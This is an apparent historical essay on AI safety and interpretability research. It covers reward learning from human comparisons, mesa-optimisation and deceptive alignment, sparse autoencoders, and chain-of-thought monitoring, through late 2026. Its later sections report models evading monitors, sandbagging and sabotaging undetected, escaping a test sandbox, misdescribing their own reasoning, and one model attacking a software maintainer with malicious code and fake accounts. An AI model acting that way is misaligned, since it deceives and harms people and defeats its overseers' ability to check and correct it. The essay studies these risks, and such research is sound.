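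Interpretability appears near the end, outside the five problems, as a one-line question about how people can understand what complicated machine learning systems are doing. It is in a list of related subjects that also includes privacy, fairness, security, misuse and policy, and Amodei and colleagues described research on all of them as urgent and promising. They did not explain why they left interpretability out of the five. Indifference is an unlikely reason, since Olah was one of the two lead authors. They were looking for accident problems that were ready for experiments, and may have thought of interpretability as a tool for studying several of them.

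They also wrote about ordinary accidents instead of superintelligence, because they thought extreme scenarios led to speculative discussions that lacked precision. This made the subject easier for machine learning researchers to take up, and it meant the agenda started from the systems those researchers were already building.

### Christiano's case for working with existing methods

In November 2016 Christiano argued more explicitly for starting there. He put the probability of "prosaic" AGI, built by scaling up existing techniques without any new idea about how intelligence works, at more than 10%. One lesson of the previous 30 years, he wrote, was that learning algorithms with plenty of data and computing power did surprisingly well compared with methods that required people to understand how to think.

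The most likely way to train such a system was reinforcement learning, in which a program tries actions and training makes the ones that lead to high reward more common. Engineers could use this to maximise a number they could calculate, but nobody knew how to use it to make a system do what people wanted. Christiano imagined an automated company trained to maximise profit. It might make cheaper products, but it might also manipulate governments or extort money. Its owners could keep it weak enough to control, but this would give less careful competitors an advantage.

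Christiano thought researchers could start on this problem immediately because they already knew roughly what a prosaic system would look like. He argued that not knowing its exact design mattered less than it seemed. If the most likely design had a 25% chance of being right, researchers who worked on it would have a quarter of the impact they would have had with perfect foresight, so waiting for certainty could make their work at most four times as effective.

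Some researchers, especially at MIRI, believed that nobody could make a prosaic system safe. Christiano answered that it is very hard to show that a problem has no solution, and that no argument that this one was unsolvable came close to being rigorous. If safety was impossible, the world needed to know, because countries and companies would then have to agree not to build such systems. His argument is a good reason to try, but a weaker reason to expect success. Researchers might also find a method that works on weak systems and learn too late that it fails on stronger ones.

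### Teaching a goal by comparing clips

The following year Christiano, by then at OpenAI, worked with researchers at DeepMind on one part of the problem. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) aimed to train a program to do things that people can recognise but cannot easily define, such as a good backflip.

Their method runs three processes at once. A neural network controls a simulated robot or plays a video game. People watch pairs of clips of its behaviour, each one or two seconds long, and choose the better clip. A second network, the reward predictor, learns from these choices to give each moment a score, and reinforcement learning trains the first network to get high scores. The predictor turns its scores into a probability:

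chance that a person prefers clip 1 = e^(score of clip 1) ÷ (e^(score of clip 1) + e^(score of clip 2))

If clip 1 scores 2 and clip 2 scores 1, the predictor gives clip 1 a 73% chance of being chosen. The penalty for each prediction is minus the natural logarithm of the probability assigned to the person's actual choice. Here the penalty is 0.31 if the person chooses clip 1 and 1.31 if she chooses clip 2. If she chooses clip 2, training raises the scores of moments like those in that clip. Christiano and colleagues assumed that people answer at random 10% of the time, so that one careless choice would not distort the scores too much.

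| Task | Human comparisons | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Eight simulated robotics tasks | 700 each | Usually close to training on the true reward |
| Seven Atari games | 5,500 each | Better than training on the true reward in Enduro, a driving game, but never past the first level of Qbert |
| Backflips by a one-legged robot | 900 | Repeated backflips, landing upright |
| Running on one leg | 800 | Moved forward on one leg |
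| Keeping level with other cars in Enduro | About 1,300 | Worked for much of the time, but changes of background confused it |

The method needed little human time. People gave feedback on less than 1% of what the program did, and a typical comparison took them three to five seconds, so an Atari game needed about five hours of work. At the American minimum wage, this cost about $36, compared with $25 for the computing.

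When Christiano and colleagues collected all the comparisons at the beginning of training, the predictor learned only part of the goal. In Pong, a table tennis game, one program learned to avoid losing points but not to score them, and it played endless rallies. Collecting new comparisons throughout training helped prevent this, because people saw the strange behaviour and could rate it lower.

This gives people a kind of control that the programmer of a loan rule lacks, because they can teach a goal they cannot write down. However, the goal is now stored in the weights of a second neural network, which is as hard to interpret as the first. People can also teach only what they can see. The original robotics tasks penalised large forces in the joints, but the researchers removed this penalty because viewers could not see the forces in a clip.

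Christiano has used the example of a particle accelerator to illustrate the difficulty with more advanced systems. An AI recommends a design and justifies it with physics that nobody can follow. People can approve the design and see what happens, or they can reject everything they don't understand and give up much of what the AI could do. Comparing clips of the finished accelerator wouldn't help them decide, because it would already have been built.

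Christiano later ran OpenAI's language model alignment team (Filan 2021). Researchers still build on the 2017 method. *Fusing Rewards and Preferences in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) presents a method that also learns from comparisons, but calculates the chance of each preference from how likely the program is to act in each of the two ways.

### DeepMind finds a place for interpretability

In 2018 Ortega and Maini of DeepMind divided safety research into specification, robustness and assurance. Ecoffet, Clune and Lehman illustrated these categories with a robot vacuum cleaner in *Open Questions in Creating Safe Open-ended AI* (2020). If the robot is rewarded for collecting dirt, it may puncture its own bag and collect the same dirt forever, which is a specification problem. If it breaks a vase because it has never encountered one before, that is a robustness problem. Assurance concerns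 whether people can understand what the robot is doing and safely turn it off.

A year earlier, DeepMind's *AI Safety Gridworlds* (2017) had sorted a set of small test environments into only two categories, specification problems and robustness problems. Standard learning programs earned the visible reward quite well but failed the specification problems, because they had not been designed to handle them. Adding assurance as a third category made understanding a system one of the main tasks of safety research, whereas *Concrete Problems* had given that task one line.

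It also treated understanding as necessary alongside an off switch, as Wiener had in 1960 when he warned that an operator must know when to use one. Later definitions of control include more than an off switch. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) says people should be able to pause, redirect, stop and reverse an AI agent's actions through mechanisms the agent cannot tamper with.

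### MIRI looks for a replacement

In *New paper*, an announcement from 2016, MIRI planned to spend about half of its research time on the possibility that advanced AI would arrive fairly soon and descend from current machine learning. One of its eight new topics was how to train systems that help a supervisor understand the reasons for their actions. The other half of its time would still go to the mathematics of reasoning and decision-making, which might apply to any kind of AI. MIRI preferred to start with the problems that people understood least, while *Concrete Problems* started with those that researchers could study in existing systems.

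By 2018 MIRI's leaders had become more ambitious. In their new programme they sought an alternative to gradient descent, with foundations for optimisation (the search for whatever scores best on some measure) "designed for transparency and alignability from the get-go". MIRI's executive director, Nate Soares, explained that even great progress in making current systems more robust would leave an AGI built on similar principles "too opaque to align in practice".

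The example of evolution also worried Soares, because it had produced general intelligence without any model of what it was doing. Evolution selected people for passing on their genes, but they came to pursue things that were only correlated with this, such as sweet food and sex, and they now use birth control to have sex without passing on their genes. Soares feared that engineers could likewise reach AGI through huge amounts of gradient descent, then find that it pursued something other than what they had trained it for.

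MIRI's researchers wrote experimental software, much of it in Haskell, a language in which programmers can specify precisely what kind of data each function takes and returns. Their programme was not a return to the logic-based AI of earlier decades, and they did not expect their methods to compete with neural networks at tasks such as sorting pictures.

Soares used interval arithmetic to illustrate the kind of result he hoped for. An ordinary program might give the square root of 2 as 1.414, with a small rounding error that the user cannot see. Interval arithmetic gives a lower and an upper limit, such as 1.414 and 1.415, and guarantees that the answer lies between them. People can then see how far to trust the calculation, though it runs no faster.

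MIRI kept most of this work private. Its leaders feared that a better understanding of optimisation might help others build more powerful AI, and found that researchers thought more freely when they did not have to consider publication. They accepted that secrecy would make it harder to recruit people, get useful criticism and show donors what MIRI was achieving.

The programme was MIRI's main effort for about three years. In MIRI's *2020 updates and strategy* (2020), Soares wrote that it had "largely failed", because neither he nor Yudkowsky had enough hope in it to continue. He did not know whether they had carried it out badly, the problem was too hard or the theory was wrong. They also thought the work was too slow to be ready before AGI. Some staff left, and others tried to rescue parts of it. MIRI's leaders were no more optimistic about the methods other safety researchers preferred.

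A small group's failure over three years is weak evidence that nobody can replace gradient descent with something more transparent. Because the work was private, outsiders cannot judge how close it came to succeeding or learn much from its mistakes. But the failure left safety researchers without a substitute for deep learning, which was improving quickly.

### When training finds a program with its own goal

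With support from MIRI, Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019) turned Soares's comparison with evolution into a more careful argument in *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*. Like Karpathy, they began with the idea that training searches among possible programs. They then asked what might happen if the search found a program that also searches.

A trained program that finds its way through a maze might compare possible routes and choose the best. Hubinger and colleagues called such a program a mesa-optimiser, from a Greek word for "below", and the training process the base optimiser. Many useful things are not optimisers. A bottle cap keeps water in because somebody designed it to, but it does not compare different ways of doing so.

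Such a system has two objectives. Engineers write the base objective, which training uses to score programs. The learned program chooses its actions using the mesa-objective, which nobody writes. The outer alignment problem is making the base objective match what people want, and the inner alignment problem is making the mesa-objective match the base objective.

In one example, a program gets one point for reaching the door of a maze, and every door in training is red. Training might produce a program that plans a route to the door or one that plans a route to anything red. If nothing else in the training mazes is red, both programs would go to the door and earn the same score.

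| Mazes | Points for door-seeking program | Points for red-seeking program |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 training mazes | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| 200 new mazes of the same kind | 200 | 200 |
| 200 mazes with a blue door and a red chair | 200 | 0 |
| 1,000 training mazes, 50 with a blue door and a red chair | 1,000 | 950 |

Training on the original mazes does not favor either program, and testing on similar mazes does not distinguish them. In new mazes with blue doors, the red-seeking program still plans efficient routes, but they lead to the chair instead of the door.

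The remedy in the last row is to give 50 of the training mazes blue doors and red chairs, so that the red-seeking program scores lower and training can reject it. But this works only if somebody thinks to vary the colour. If every door is also the tallest thing in its maze, a program that seeks tall things still scores 1,000. Ordinary testing would have missed the asthma fault in the pneumonia model for the same reason. In both cases, someone who could read the program might find the fault before the program was used.

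A program can make this mistake without planning, since a simple habit of turning towards red would also lead it to the chair. Planning makes the mistake more serious, because the program can then pursue the wrong goal competently in places it has never seen.

### Why training might produce a planner, and why it might deceive

Hubinger and colleagues gave two main reasons why training might favour planners. One is that a planner can be short. A list of every turn in a long maze takes up more space than a general method for finding routes. If training favours simple programs, it might produce the general method even from a single maze.

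The other reason is that a planner can adapt to many situations. They expressed this with a formula for the total search effort that goes into each situation:

effort per situation = (P − f(x)) ÷ N + x

Here P is the total effort available in training, N is the number of different situations, and x is how much searching the finished program does itself. Building that ability uses f(x) of the training effort. Suppose P is 1,000 and each unit of x takes 100 units of effort to build. A program that does no searching gets 1,000 ÷ N, while one with the maximum x of 10 gets 10, because building it uses all the training effort. With 10 situations, the program without search does better, by 100 to 10, but with 1,000 the program that searches does better, by 10 to 1. Hubinger and colleagues called this a toy model with "many questionable simplifying assumptions", so it explains why variety might favour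 search but cannot predict when that will happen.

They considered deceptive alignment especially dangerous. In their example, an agent starts in the bottom left corner of a three-by-three grid. Training rewards it for going to corner A, but its own objective is to reach corner B in as many runs as possible. There are two training runs, followed by three runs in which nobody changes the agent. If it goes to B in the first run, training replaces its objective with A, and it reaches B only once. If it goes to A in both training runs, it keeps its objective and can then go to B three times. An agent that understood this would go to A during training and to B afterward.

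For an agent to feign good behaviour in training, its objective must extend beyond the current run. The agent must also know roughly what training is selecting for and expect the selection to end. If a system meets all these conditions, its good behaviour in training is weak evidence of what it will do later. More comparisons of clips would not necessarily help, because the agent would be producing the clips that people prefer.

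Hubinger and colleagues had no example of a real system deceiving its makers. They wrote that the systems of 2019 did not produce dangerous mesa-optimisers and that nobody knew whether future ones would. Checking was difficult because "optimiser" had no precise general definition and researchers could not interpret networks well enough to tell. The argument by Hubinger and colleagues shows that a trained system could deceive its makers under certain conditions, but not how likely those conditions are.

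Their possible remedies had similar difficulties. Engineers could keep each system's tasks narrow, so that it needed less planning. They could look for training situations that expose every wrong objective, but this becomes exponentially harder as the right objective becomes more complex. Or they could select programs partly by their inner workings, which would require much better interpretability. This last remedy gave interpretability a more specific purpose than it had in *Concrete Problems*, close to the auditing that Olah hoped for.

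*The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) reported that scientists still largely did not know what coherent goals, if any, the most advanced systems had. In practice, alignment researchers therefore aimed to make systems behave as intended and left the question of their goals open.

### The reasons researchers gave

Safety researchers may have made these choices because deep learning worked so well that any realistic plan had to include it. Their own statements mostly support this explanation. Another explanation is that AI practitioners cared little about understanding their models, so safety researchers had to accept opaque ones.

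Christiano's argument relied on how well learning had done against methods based on understanding. DeepMind's *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018) assumed that a system could learn accurately enough what its users wanted, partly on the grounds that deep learning could already tell cats from dogs, a distinction people find hard to define in writing. Amodei and colleagues were also responding to what the technology could do, and pointed to the promise of reinforcement learning, more complex environments and growing autonomy.

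Some evidence suggests that attitudes played a role. Bostrom and Yudkowsky complained that machine learning journals rarely discussed qualities such as resistance to manipulation and focused more on how algorithms ran on larger computers. But they wrote this before deep learning became dominant, and they were asking more of the field, not accepting what it produced. Christiano's worry about careless competitors was about commercial pressure, which can lead people to choose opaque systems even if they would prefer ones they understand.

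MIRI's leaders also saw deep learning succeed, so its success cannot explain the whole division. Soares wrote in 2018 that the speed of progress in deep learning alarmed many at MIRI and made them more eager to find a replacement for it. They disagreed with Christiano about whether anyone could make a trained network safe, and neither side had strong evidence. The two sides still took each other seriously. Soares called Christiano a top-tier researcher working directly on the central problem, and Christiano and Jan Leike of DeepMind commented on drafts of *Risks from Learned Optimization*.

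Safety researchers and the people promoting learned software also knew each other. Karpathy read a draft of Christiano and colleagues' work on human preferences, which appeared five months before *Software 2.0*, but neither work credits the other side with changing its view of whether people need to understand a network. Practitioners' attitudes may have mattered indirectly. If companies had insisted on readable models, they would have adopted deep learning more slowly, and safety researchers might have had more time to look for an alternative. However, none of the researchers gave this as a reason for the work they chose.

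## What the AI laboratories did with interpretability, 2021 to December 2026

*Concrete Problems* had two lead authors, Olah and Dario Amodei, who went on to found Anthropic with several colleagues. Amodei wrote in *The Urgency of Interpretability* in April 2025 that they decided to make Olah's research "a central part of the new company's direction". His case for the research began with how AI systems are made. A video game character speaks a line because somebody programmed it to, but nobody wrote the steps by which a language model summarises a financial document. Amodei borrowed Olah's saying that such systems are "grown more than they are built".

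Amodei gave his account four years later, as chief executive of a company that hoped to make money from interpretability, but Anthropic's earliest research fits it. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, described in *A technical primer on mechanistic interpretability*, came from a team led by Olah that included Nelson Elhage, Neel Nanda and Catherine Olsson. The team found a copying mechanism in small language models. If a text mentions Joan Whitfield once and later has the word "Joan", the mechanism finds the earlier "Joan" and raises the score of "Whitfield", the word that followed it.

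Nanda later led the mechanistic interpretability team at Google DeepMind, so the two programmes shared people as well as methods. OpenAI continued this kind of research after Olah left. In 2023 its researchers used GPT-4 to describe each of the roughly 300,000 neurons in an older model, GPT-2, though most descriptions predicted the neurons' behaviour poorly. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025), published in January 2025, had co-authors from Anthropic, Google DeepMind, several nonprofits and universities including Harvard and MIT. Robert Wiblin, who interviewed Nanda for the 80,000 Hours Podcast, estimated that the field had grown from a handful of researchers to hundreds in five years.

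### More features than neurons

Amodei recalled that some neurons in language models had a clear meaning, like the curve detectors in vision models, but that the vast majority responded to an incoherent mixture of words and concepts. Olah's group had already seen this phenomenon, called superposition, in the neurons that detected both dogs and cars.

Sharing neurons like this works well when features are rare. In the earlier example, three neurons represented four features, and the readings went wrong only when a photograph contained both a dog and a car. Suppose dogs and cars each appear in 1% of photographs, independently of each other. Both then appear in only one photograph in 10,000, so the network can represent the extra feature with very few errors. If each appears in 30% of photographs, both appear in 9%, and the readings go wrong far more often. Most things people write about are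 rare, such as a particular bridge or a particular mistake in a computer program, so superposition is very useful to a language model. In 2022 Anthropic's researchers trained tiny networks on artificial data and found that the networks represented more features as the features became rarer.

### How a sparse autoencoder works

Anthropic and other researchers independently turned to the sparse autoencoder, a method that Amodei traced to signal processing. A sparse autoencoder is a small neural network trained on another network's activations, and it describes each set of activations as a combination of features. There are many more features than neurons, but only a few should be active at once.

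feature strengths = encoder weights × activations + constants, with negative results set to zero

reconstruction = the sum of each feature's strength × its direction

loss = squared error of the reconstruction + λ × the sum of the feature strengths

A feature's direction is its pattern across the neurons, here with a fixed length of one. Training adjusts the encoder weights and the directions to make the loss small over many millions of examples. The first part of the loss measures the reconstruction error. The second part, the sparsity penalty, discourages the autoencoder from using many features. The researchers choose the penalty's strength, λ.

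In the earlier example, a car activated three neurons at 0.5 each, and each neuron also detected one breed of dog. Suppose an autoencoder has a feature for each breed and one for cars, and λ is 0.1.

| Description of the car photograph | Squared error | Sparsity penalty | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| No features | 0.750 | 0 | 0.750 |
| Three breeds, each at 0.5 | 0 | 0.150 | 0.150 |
| A car at 0.87 | 0 | 0.087 | 0.087 |
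| A car at 0.82 | 0.002 | 0.082 | 0.084 |

Three dog features at half strength reproduce the activations perfectly, but a single car feature does so with a smaller penalty, so training favours the description a person would give. The last row has the lowest loss, although it slightly understates the strength of the car feature. A penalty on strength causes every feature to be understated in this way.

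The penalty can also produce features that the network does not represent as single things. A photograph with the first breed and a car gives activations of 1.5, 0.5 and 0.5. Describing it as a dog plus a car gives a loss of 0.19, while one feature for "dog beside a car" would give 0.17. If such photographs are common and the autoencoder has spare features, training may create the combined feature. The list of features therefore depends partly on the training data, λ and the number of features the researchers allow, as well as on the network.

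### What the Claude 3 Sonnet work found and left out

Anthropic first published results in October 2023, for a small model with one layer of 512 neurons. The autoencoder split this layer's activity into more than 4,000 features, including ones for DNA sequences and legal language. In May 2024 the team applied the method to Claude 3 Sonnet, a commercial model. The team's largest autoencoder had room for 34 million features, all from a single layer near the middle of the network.

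One feature responded to mentions of the Golden Gate Bridge in English and other languages, and to photographs of it. Others responded to errors in code, flattery and deception. Amodei gave subtler examples, such as "genres of music that express discontent". Because the researchers could not label millions of features by hand, they used another language model to label each one from the texts that activated it.

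The researchers could also test what a feature did. When they held the bridge feature at ten times its normal maximum, the model began to describe itself as the Golden Gate Bridge. Anthropic briefly let the public talk to this version. An experiment like this is better evidence than a saliency map, because the researchers changed one thing inside the network and the model's behaviour changed as they expected from their interpretation of the feature.

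The features still left up to 35% of the variation in the layer's activations unexplained. Claude 3 Sonnet could name every borough of London, but the team found features for only about 60% of them. About 65% of the 34 million features never became active in a sample of ten million word fragments, so only about 12 million were in use. Amodei's later figure of "over 30 million" appears to include the inactive ones. He thought even a small model might contain a billion or more features. Finding every feature by this method might have taken more computing than training the model did.

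A model must represent deception to summarise a spy novel, so the existence of the deception feature is not evidence that the model deceives anyone.

OpenAI published a similar study in June 2024, with 16 million features from GPT-4. It measured what the features missed in a more practical way, by running GPT-4 with the autoencoder's reconstruction in place of the real activations. The model's predictions became about as poor as those of a model trained with a tenth of the computation. OpenAI gave much the same reason for the work as Anthropic. It said that engineers can design and repair a car from the specifications of its parts, but that people design only the training of a neural network.

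### Amodei's target for 2027

In March 2025 Anthropic's researchers began to connect features into circuits inside Claude, a commercial model. When someone asked it for the capital of the state containing Dallas, they could see the "Dallas" feature activate one for Texas, which then combined with "capital" to produce "Austin". They also found that Claude gave a false account of its own arithmetic. It added 36 and 59 by estimating the rough size of the answer and separately working out the last digit, but when asked how, it described carrying the one, as taught in school. Norvig had predicted in 2017 that machines would explain themselves in this way, and the circuit now let people compare the explanation with the actual computation.

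Anthropic acknowledged that the method captured only a fraction of the computation, even for short, simple prompts, and that some of what it showed might come from the tool rather than the model. A researcher needed a few hours to understand the circuits for a prompt of a few dozen words, but a modern model may write thousands of words while it works on a problem.

In his essay a month later, Amodei argued that many fears about AI came from not being able to see inside it. Developers could not rule out that a model was deceiving them just by talking to it, he wrote, any more than they could find out whether someone was a terrorist by asking. Lenders could not use a model for mortgage decisions that the law required them to explain. He wanted a check-up for models, like an MRI scan, that would probably find a wide range of problems, including a tendency to lie or seek power. Developers would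 scan a model, retrain it and scan it again.

He wrote that Anthropic aimed for interpretability to "reliably detect most model problems" by 2027. He expected the full scan to take longer, but bet strongly that it would work on very advanced AI within five to ten years. He feared this would be too late, because AI equivalent to "a country of geniuses in a datacenter" might arrive in 2026 or 2027. He asked other companies to spend more on interpretability and suggested that export controls on chips might give the field more time.

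As evidence that the tools were already useful, he cited a larger version of the Clarity team's auditing game, played with a language model. Three of four teams found the hidden fault, some with the help of sparse autoencoders. Those three could examine the model's training data, while the fourth could only talk to the model, as an ordinary customer would. The exercise therefore supports giving auditors better access, but it is weaker evidence for interpretability in particular. It also did not measure how many problems the tools miss in models without deliberately planted faults, which would have to be known to show that they can detect "most model problems".

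### DeepMind compares sparse autoencoders with simpler probes

A month before Amodei's essay, Google DeepMind's team had published a disappointing result. The team wanted to detect whether a user's request to a chatbot had a harmful purpose. The simplest detector was a linear probe, a weighted sum of the activations much like the bank's loan formula. The researchers trained it on labelled requests and compared it with detectors that used features from a sparse autoencoder instead of the raw activations.

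They expected the second kind, built from a few meaningful features, to do better on unfamiliar requests, such as ones disguised to trick the model. It should rely on harmfulness itself, whereas a linear probe can pick up any accidental pattern in its training examples.

The linear probe was nearly perfect, even on unfamiliar requests. A detector that used a single autoencoder feature could not even fit the training examples. With about 20 features, a detector did well on requests similar to those examples but distinctly worse on unfamiliar ones. Training the autoencoder further on chat data closed only about half of the gap. Linear probes trained on the autoencoder's reconstructions also did worse on unfamiliar requests, so the autoencoder had probably discarded some information that the task needed. The team lowered the priority of its research on sparse autoencoders.

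This was a fair test of the claim that readable features make more reliable detectors. But the researchers already knew what they were looking for and had labelled examples of it, while the pneumonia team had neither advantage. A linear probe can detect whether a request is harmful, but nobody would have trained one to check whether the model treated asthma as good for patients.

In December 2025 Nanda, Engels and colleagues looked back on this work in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*. They wrote that they had spent much of 2024 on sparse autoencoders and had learned little from their usual measure, how accurately an autoencoder reconstructed activations with a given number of features. A perfect reconstruction would have been wonderful, but they did not know how to interpret an error that fell without reaching zero. They had learned far more from tests on practical tasks. Autoencoders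 had also performed poorly at removing knowledge from a model, although the team still found them useful for discovering things they had not expected.

### "Pragmatic interpretability"

Nanda and colleagues announced that their team had given up the complete reverse engineering of networks as its main aim. The team would choose problems that seemed important for the safety of future AI and measure progress with proxy tasks, which are tests where success would be evidence of progress on the larger problem. They preferred the simplest method that worked. They said this was no longer mechanistic interpretability, but did not think the name mattered.

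Their main example came from Anthropic. In the company's usual tests for misaligned behaviour, the rate for Claude Sonnet 4.5 fell to 0%. But the model had also become much better at recognising tests, and it behaved especially well when it did. Jack Lindsey's team found a direction in the activations that corresponded to this recognition. When they subtracted it while the model was running, the rate of misaligned behaviour rose to about 8%. This did not require understanding the rest of the network. The rate in ordinary use may not be 8%, however, because the researchers had altered the model and only partly suppressed its awareness of being tested.

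Nanda and colleagues did not rule out that more ambitious goals would succeed with enough time, but Wiblin, in his summary of an interview with Nanda, described the most ambitious vision as "probably dead".

Some critics thought the change was overdue. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, had argued earlier in 2025 that a large network may be too complicated to have an explanation short enough for a person to grasp. Hinton had said something similar in 2018 about a network that recognises pedestrians. Hendrycks commented on DeepMind's announcement, thanking Nanda for changing course openly but calling the outcome "entirely foreseeable".

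Others thought DeepMind was giving up too soon. Richard Ngo, a former OpenAI researcher, commented that important discoveries usually come from open-ended curiosity, and that nobody could have asked Newton in advance how mechanics would change the world. He wrote that "everyone sure seems to have given up" on a real science of intelligence. Another commenter replied that most progress comes from small improvements. A third doubted that curiosity was a safe guide, since it had also driven the development of AI.

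*The pragmatic interpretability trap* objects more specifically that looking inside a model takes extra effort, yet the new approach compares the results with those of methods that never look inside. Research then survives by scoring well, which may not produce understanding. Olah had earlier made a similar complaint that researchers advanced their careers by setting benchmark records. But DeepMind's experience with reconstruction error suggests that researchers who avoid practical tests can also spend a year improving a number without knowing what it means.

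Full reverse engineering still had many defenders. *Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety, 2025* estimated that 100 to 200 people worked on it full time, among them Olah, Lee Sharkey and OpenAI's Leo Gao. It estimated that 30 to 60 worked on the pragmatic approach, but the groups overlap, since it listed Sharkey under both. Defenders of reverse engineering mainly argue that someone who knows a model's actual algorithm can predict what it will do in situations that nobody has tested, which they could not do with a probe for harmful requests.

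In November 2025 Gao's group at OpenAI had reported on small language models trained with almost all their weights forced to zero, so that each neuron had few connections and less opportunity to mix several meanings. The group could trace complete circuits in these models for simple tasks, such as closing a quotation in a computer program with the same kind of mark that opened it. This approach is closer to Rudin's advice to build readable models than to Olah's plan to decipher unreadable ones. However, the models needed far more computing than ordinary ones to reach the same ability.

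### Reading what a model writes

While researchers argued over activations, laboratories increasingly relied on an easier method, monitoring a model's chain of thought. From 2024 they trained models to write out this reasoning, often thousands of words long, before answering. Another model can read the text and alert someone if it contains a plan to cheat or do harm. Unlike features, the text is already in a language people can read.

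A model's written reasoning is informative partly because each pass through a network has a fixed number of steps, as Karpathy had noted, which limits what the network can work out in one pass. To multiply 47 by 86, a model might have to write that 47 × 80 is 3,760 and 47 × 6 is 282, then read both numbers back before it can add them. A person or another program can read them too. A stronger model that can do the whole calculation in one pass writes only 4,042, so there are no intermediate steps to read.

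In July 2025, Korbak, Balesni and colleagues called monitoring a model's reasoning an opportunity for safety in *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, but warned that it might be fragile. They asked developers to consider how their training and design decisions would affect monitorability. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain of thought monitorability* found that monitors that read a model's reasoning did far better than those that saw only its actions and final answers, and that longer reasoning was easier to monitor.

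Hinton and Sutskever both endorsed the paper. In 2018 Hinton had opposed making companies explain their AI, but by 2025 he was supporting efforts to keep part of a model's working visible. The two positions are compatible, because a monitor can use a chain of thought to catch bad behaviour even if the text would not satisfy a customer who wanted an explanation.

In January 2026, the Frontier Model Forum, an association of leading AI companies, also warned in its *FMF Issue Brief on Chain of Thought Monitorability* that "technical and commercial pressures" could end the ability to monitor a model's reasoning through its chain of thought. It recommended that companies consider monitorability when deciding whether to release a model.

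### Why the reasoning became harder to rely on

In an earlier study, OpenAI asked several leading models to control what they wrote in their chains of thought, and the models did surprisingly badly. OpenAI took this as good news, since a model that cannot control its reasoning text will have trouble hiding anything from a monitor.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (September 2026) reported that the new model was harder to monitor than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra was better at controlling its chain of thought and less likely to write anything incriminating there. When testers told it to evade the monitors, it could deliberately do badly on a test without being detected, and it sometimes committed sabotage undetected. OpenAI found no sign that the model was hiding messages in innocent-looking text. It concluded that developers needed ways to audit a model beyond reading its chain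 of thought.

OpenAI also judged Astra better aligned than Sol, partly because Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour in a simulation of more than 54,000 coding tasks. If the monitor that raised the flags relied partly on the models' written reasoning, the count alone cannot show how much of the drop came from better behaviour and how much from Astra revealing less in that reasoning.

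One cause of the change is that models can do more without writing anything down. The UK's AI Security Institute, a government research organisation, measured this with mathematics problems. According to 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控* (2026), a Chinese news report on the findings, Astra could solve, without written working, problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes. The best earlier model could solve problems that would take about six minutes. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra’s no-CoT Time Horizon*, a separate test on a wider range of tasks, gave a rough figure of 15 to 40 minutes. The same researchers had predicted from data up to April 2026 that models would pass seven minutes by 2028 and reach 30 by the end of the decade.

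Astra's design may have contributed. *Astra is hard to monitor*, a commentary on the release, points to recurrent depth, in which a network passes its activations through some of the same layers repeatedly before it writes the next word. This gives the model more hidden steps of computation. The commentary notes that Astra uses only a little recurrent depth and that OpenAI considers the damage so far minimal. OpenAI told Axios, for *AI models are becoming unknowable* (2026), that it had not intended Astra to write out its reasoning less often.

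AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), published on 2 December, extended these findings to other companies' models. The fuller report, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), concluded that many of the properties that make monitoring possible were weakening, some faster than AISI had expected. AISI had described how this might happen in a May report, after interviewing 25 experts.

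In one of AISI's experiments, models tried to break out of a simulated sandbox, an isolated environment that limits what a program can reach. The monitor saw their actions but not their reasoning. In the most weakly protected sandbox, a version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 without its usual safeguards escaped unnoticed in 45% of its attempts, compared with less than 15% for earlier models. The 45% excludes the 64% of runs in which Mythos 5.2 refused to try. Including those, it escaped unnoticed in about 16% of all runs. The monitor caught almost every escape that needed the most complicated steps.

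Recent models were better than earlier ones at leaving a particular subject out of their reasoning when AISI told them to, but they had difficulty doing so over tens of thousands of words. AISI gave no figure for how often models do this in ordinary use. Ordinary behaviour was also hard to test, because a pre-release version of Mythos 5.2 considered in 96% of cases that it might be in an alignment evaluation.

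A chain of thought can also be complete and still mislead the reader. In July 2026, during one of AISI's cybersecurity tests, Anthropic's Mythos 5 tried to attack people who had nothing to do with the test. According to AISI (2026), the model submitted malicious code to a software project and created fake accounts to pressure its maintainer. Nobody was harmed. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) repeated the situation in simulation for *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*. The model often wrote that its targets were simulated, but its reasons for believing so were invalid. It frequently attacked even in situations where, when asked directly, it said that an attack would hurt real people. A monitor that accepted the written reason would have concluded that the model meant no harm. Other companies' models showed similar results.

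### Translating activations into text

If a model does more of its work without writing, someone who wants to follow it has to look at the activations. In May 2026 Anthropic published a tool for this in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026). The method starts with two copies of the model being studied. The first copy receives a set of activations and describes them in words, rather than with a few features as a sparse autoencoder does. The second receives only the description and tries to rebuild the activations. Training rewards the pair when the rebuilt activations are close to the originals.

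Before Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6, researchers used the tool to find cases in which the model had recognised that it was being tested but had not written this down. They confirmed these cases with other methods. In a version of the auditing game, AI agents that used the tool were better than agents without it at working out what was wrong with a deliberately misaligned model, and could succeed without access to the model's training data.

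Training rewards a description only for helping to rebuild the activations, not for being true, so a description could contain a false statement that the second copy has learned to ignore. *The pragmatic interpretability trap* objects that the tool can invent the thoughts people are trying to monitor, and that nobody can trace a phrase in the description to the part of the activations that produced it. The researchers confirm important findings by other means, which is a reasonable answer, but this would be hard to do for every conversation a commercial model has.

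Anthropic kept its older methods. Its *Circuits Updates* (2026) for June still described sparse autoencoders as a valuable tool. The October updates reported an improvement to the Jacobian lens, which lists the concepts a model represents partway through its calculation. The lens uses the average effect of small changes in the activations, and the new version learns to leave out most of the positions in a text that give very noisy results.

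### Anthropic's new priorities

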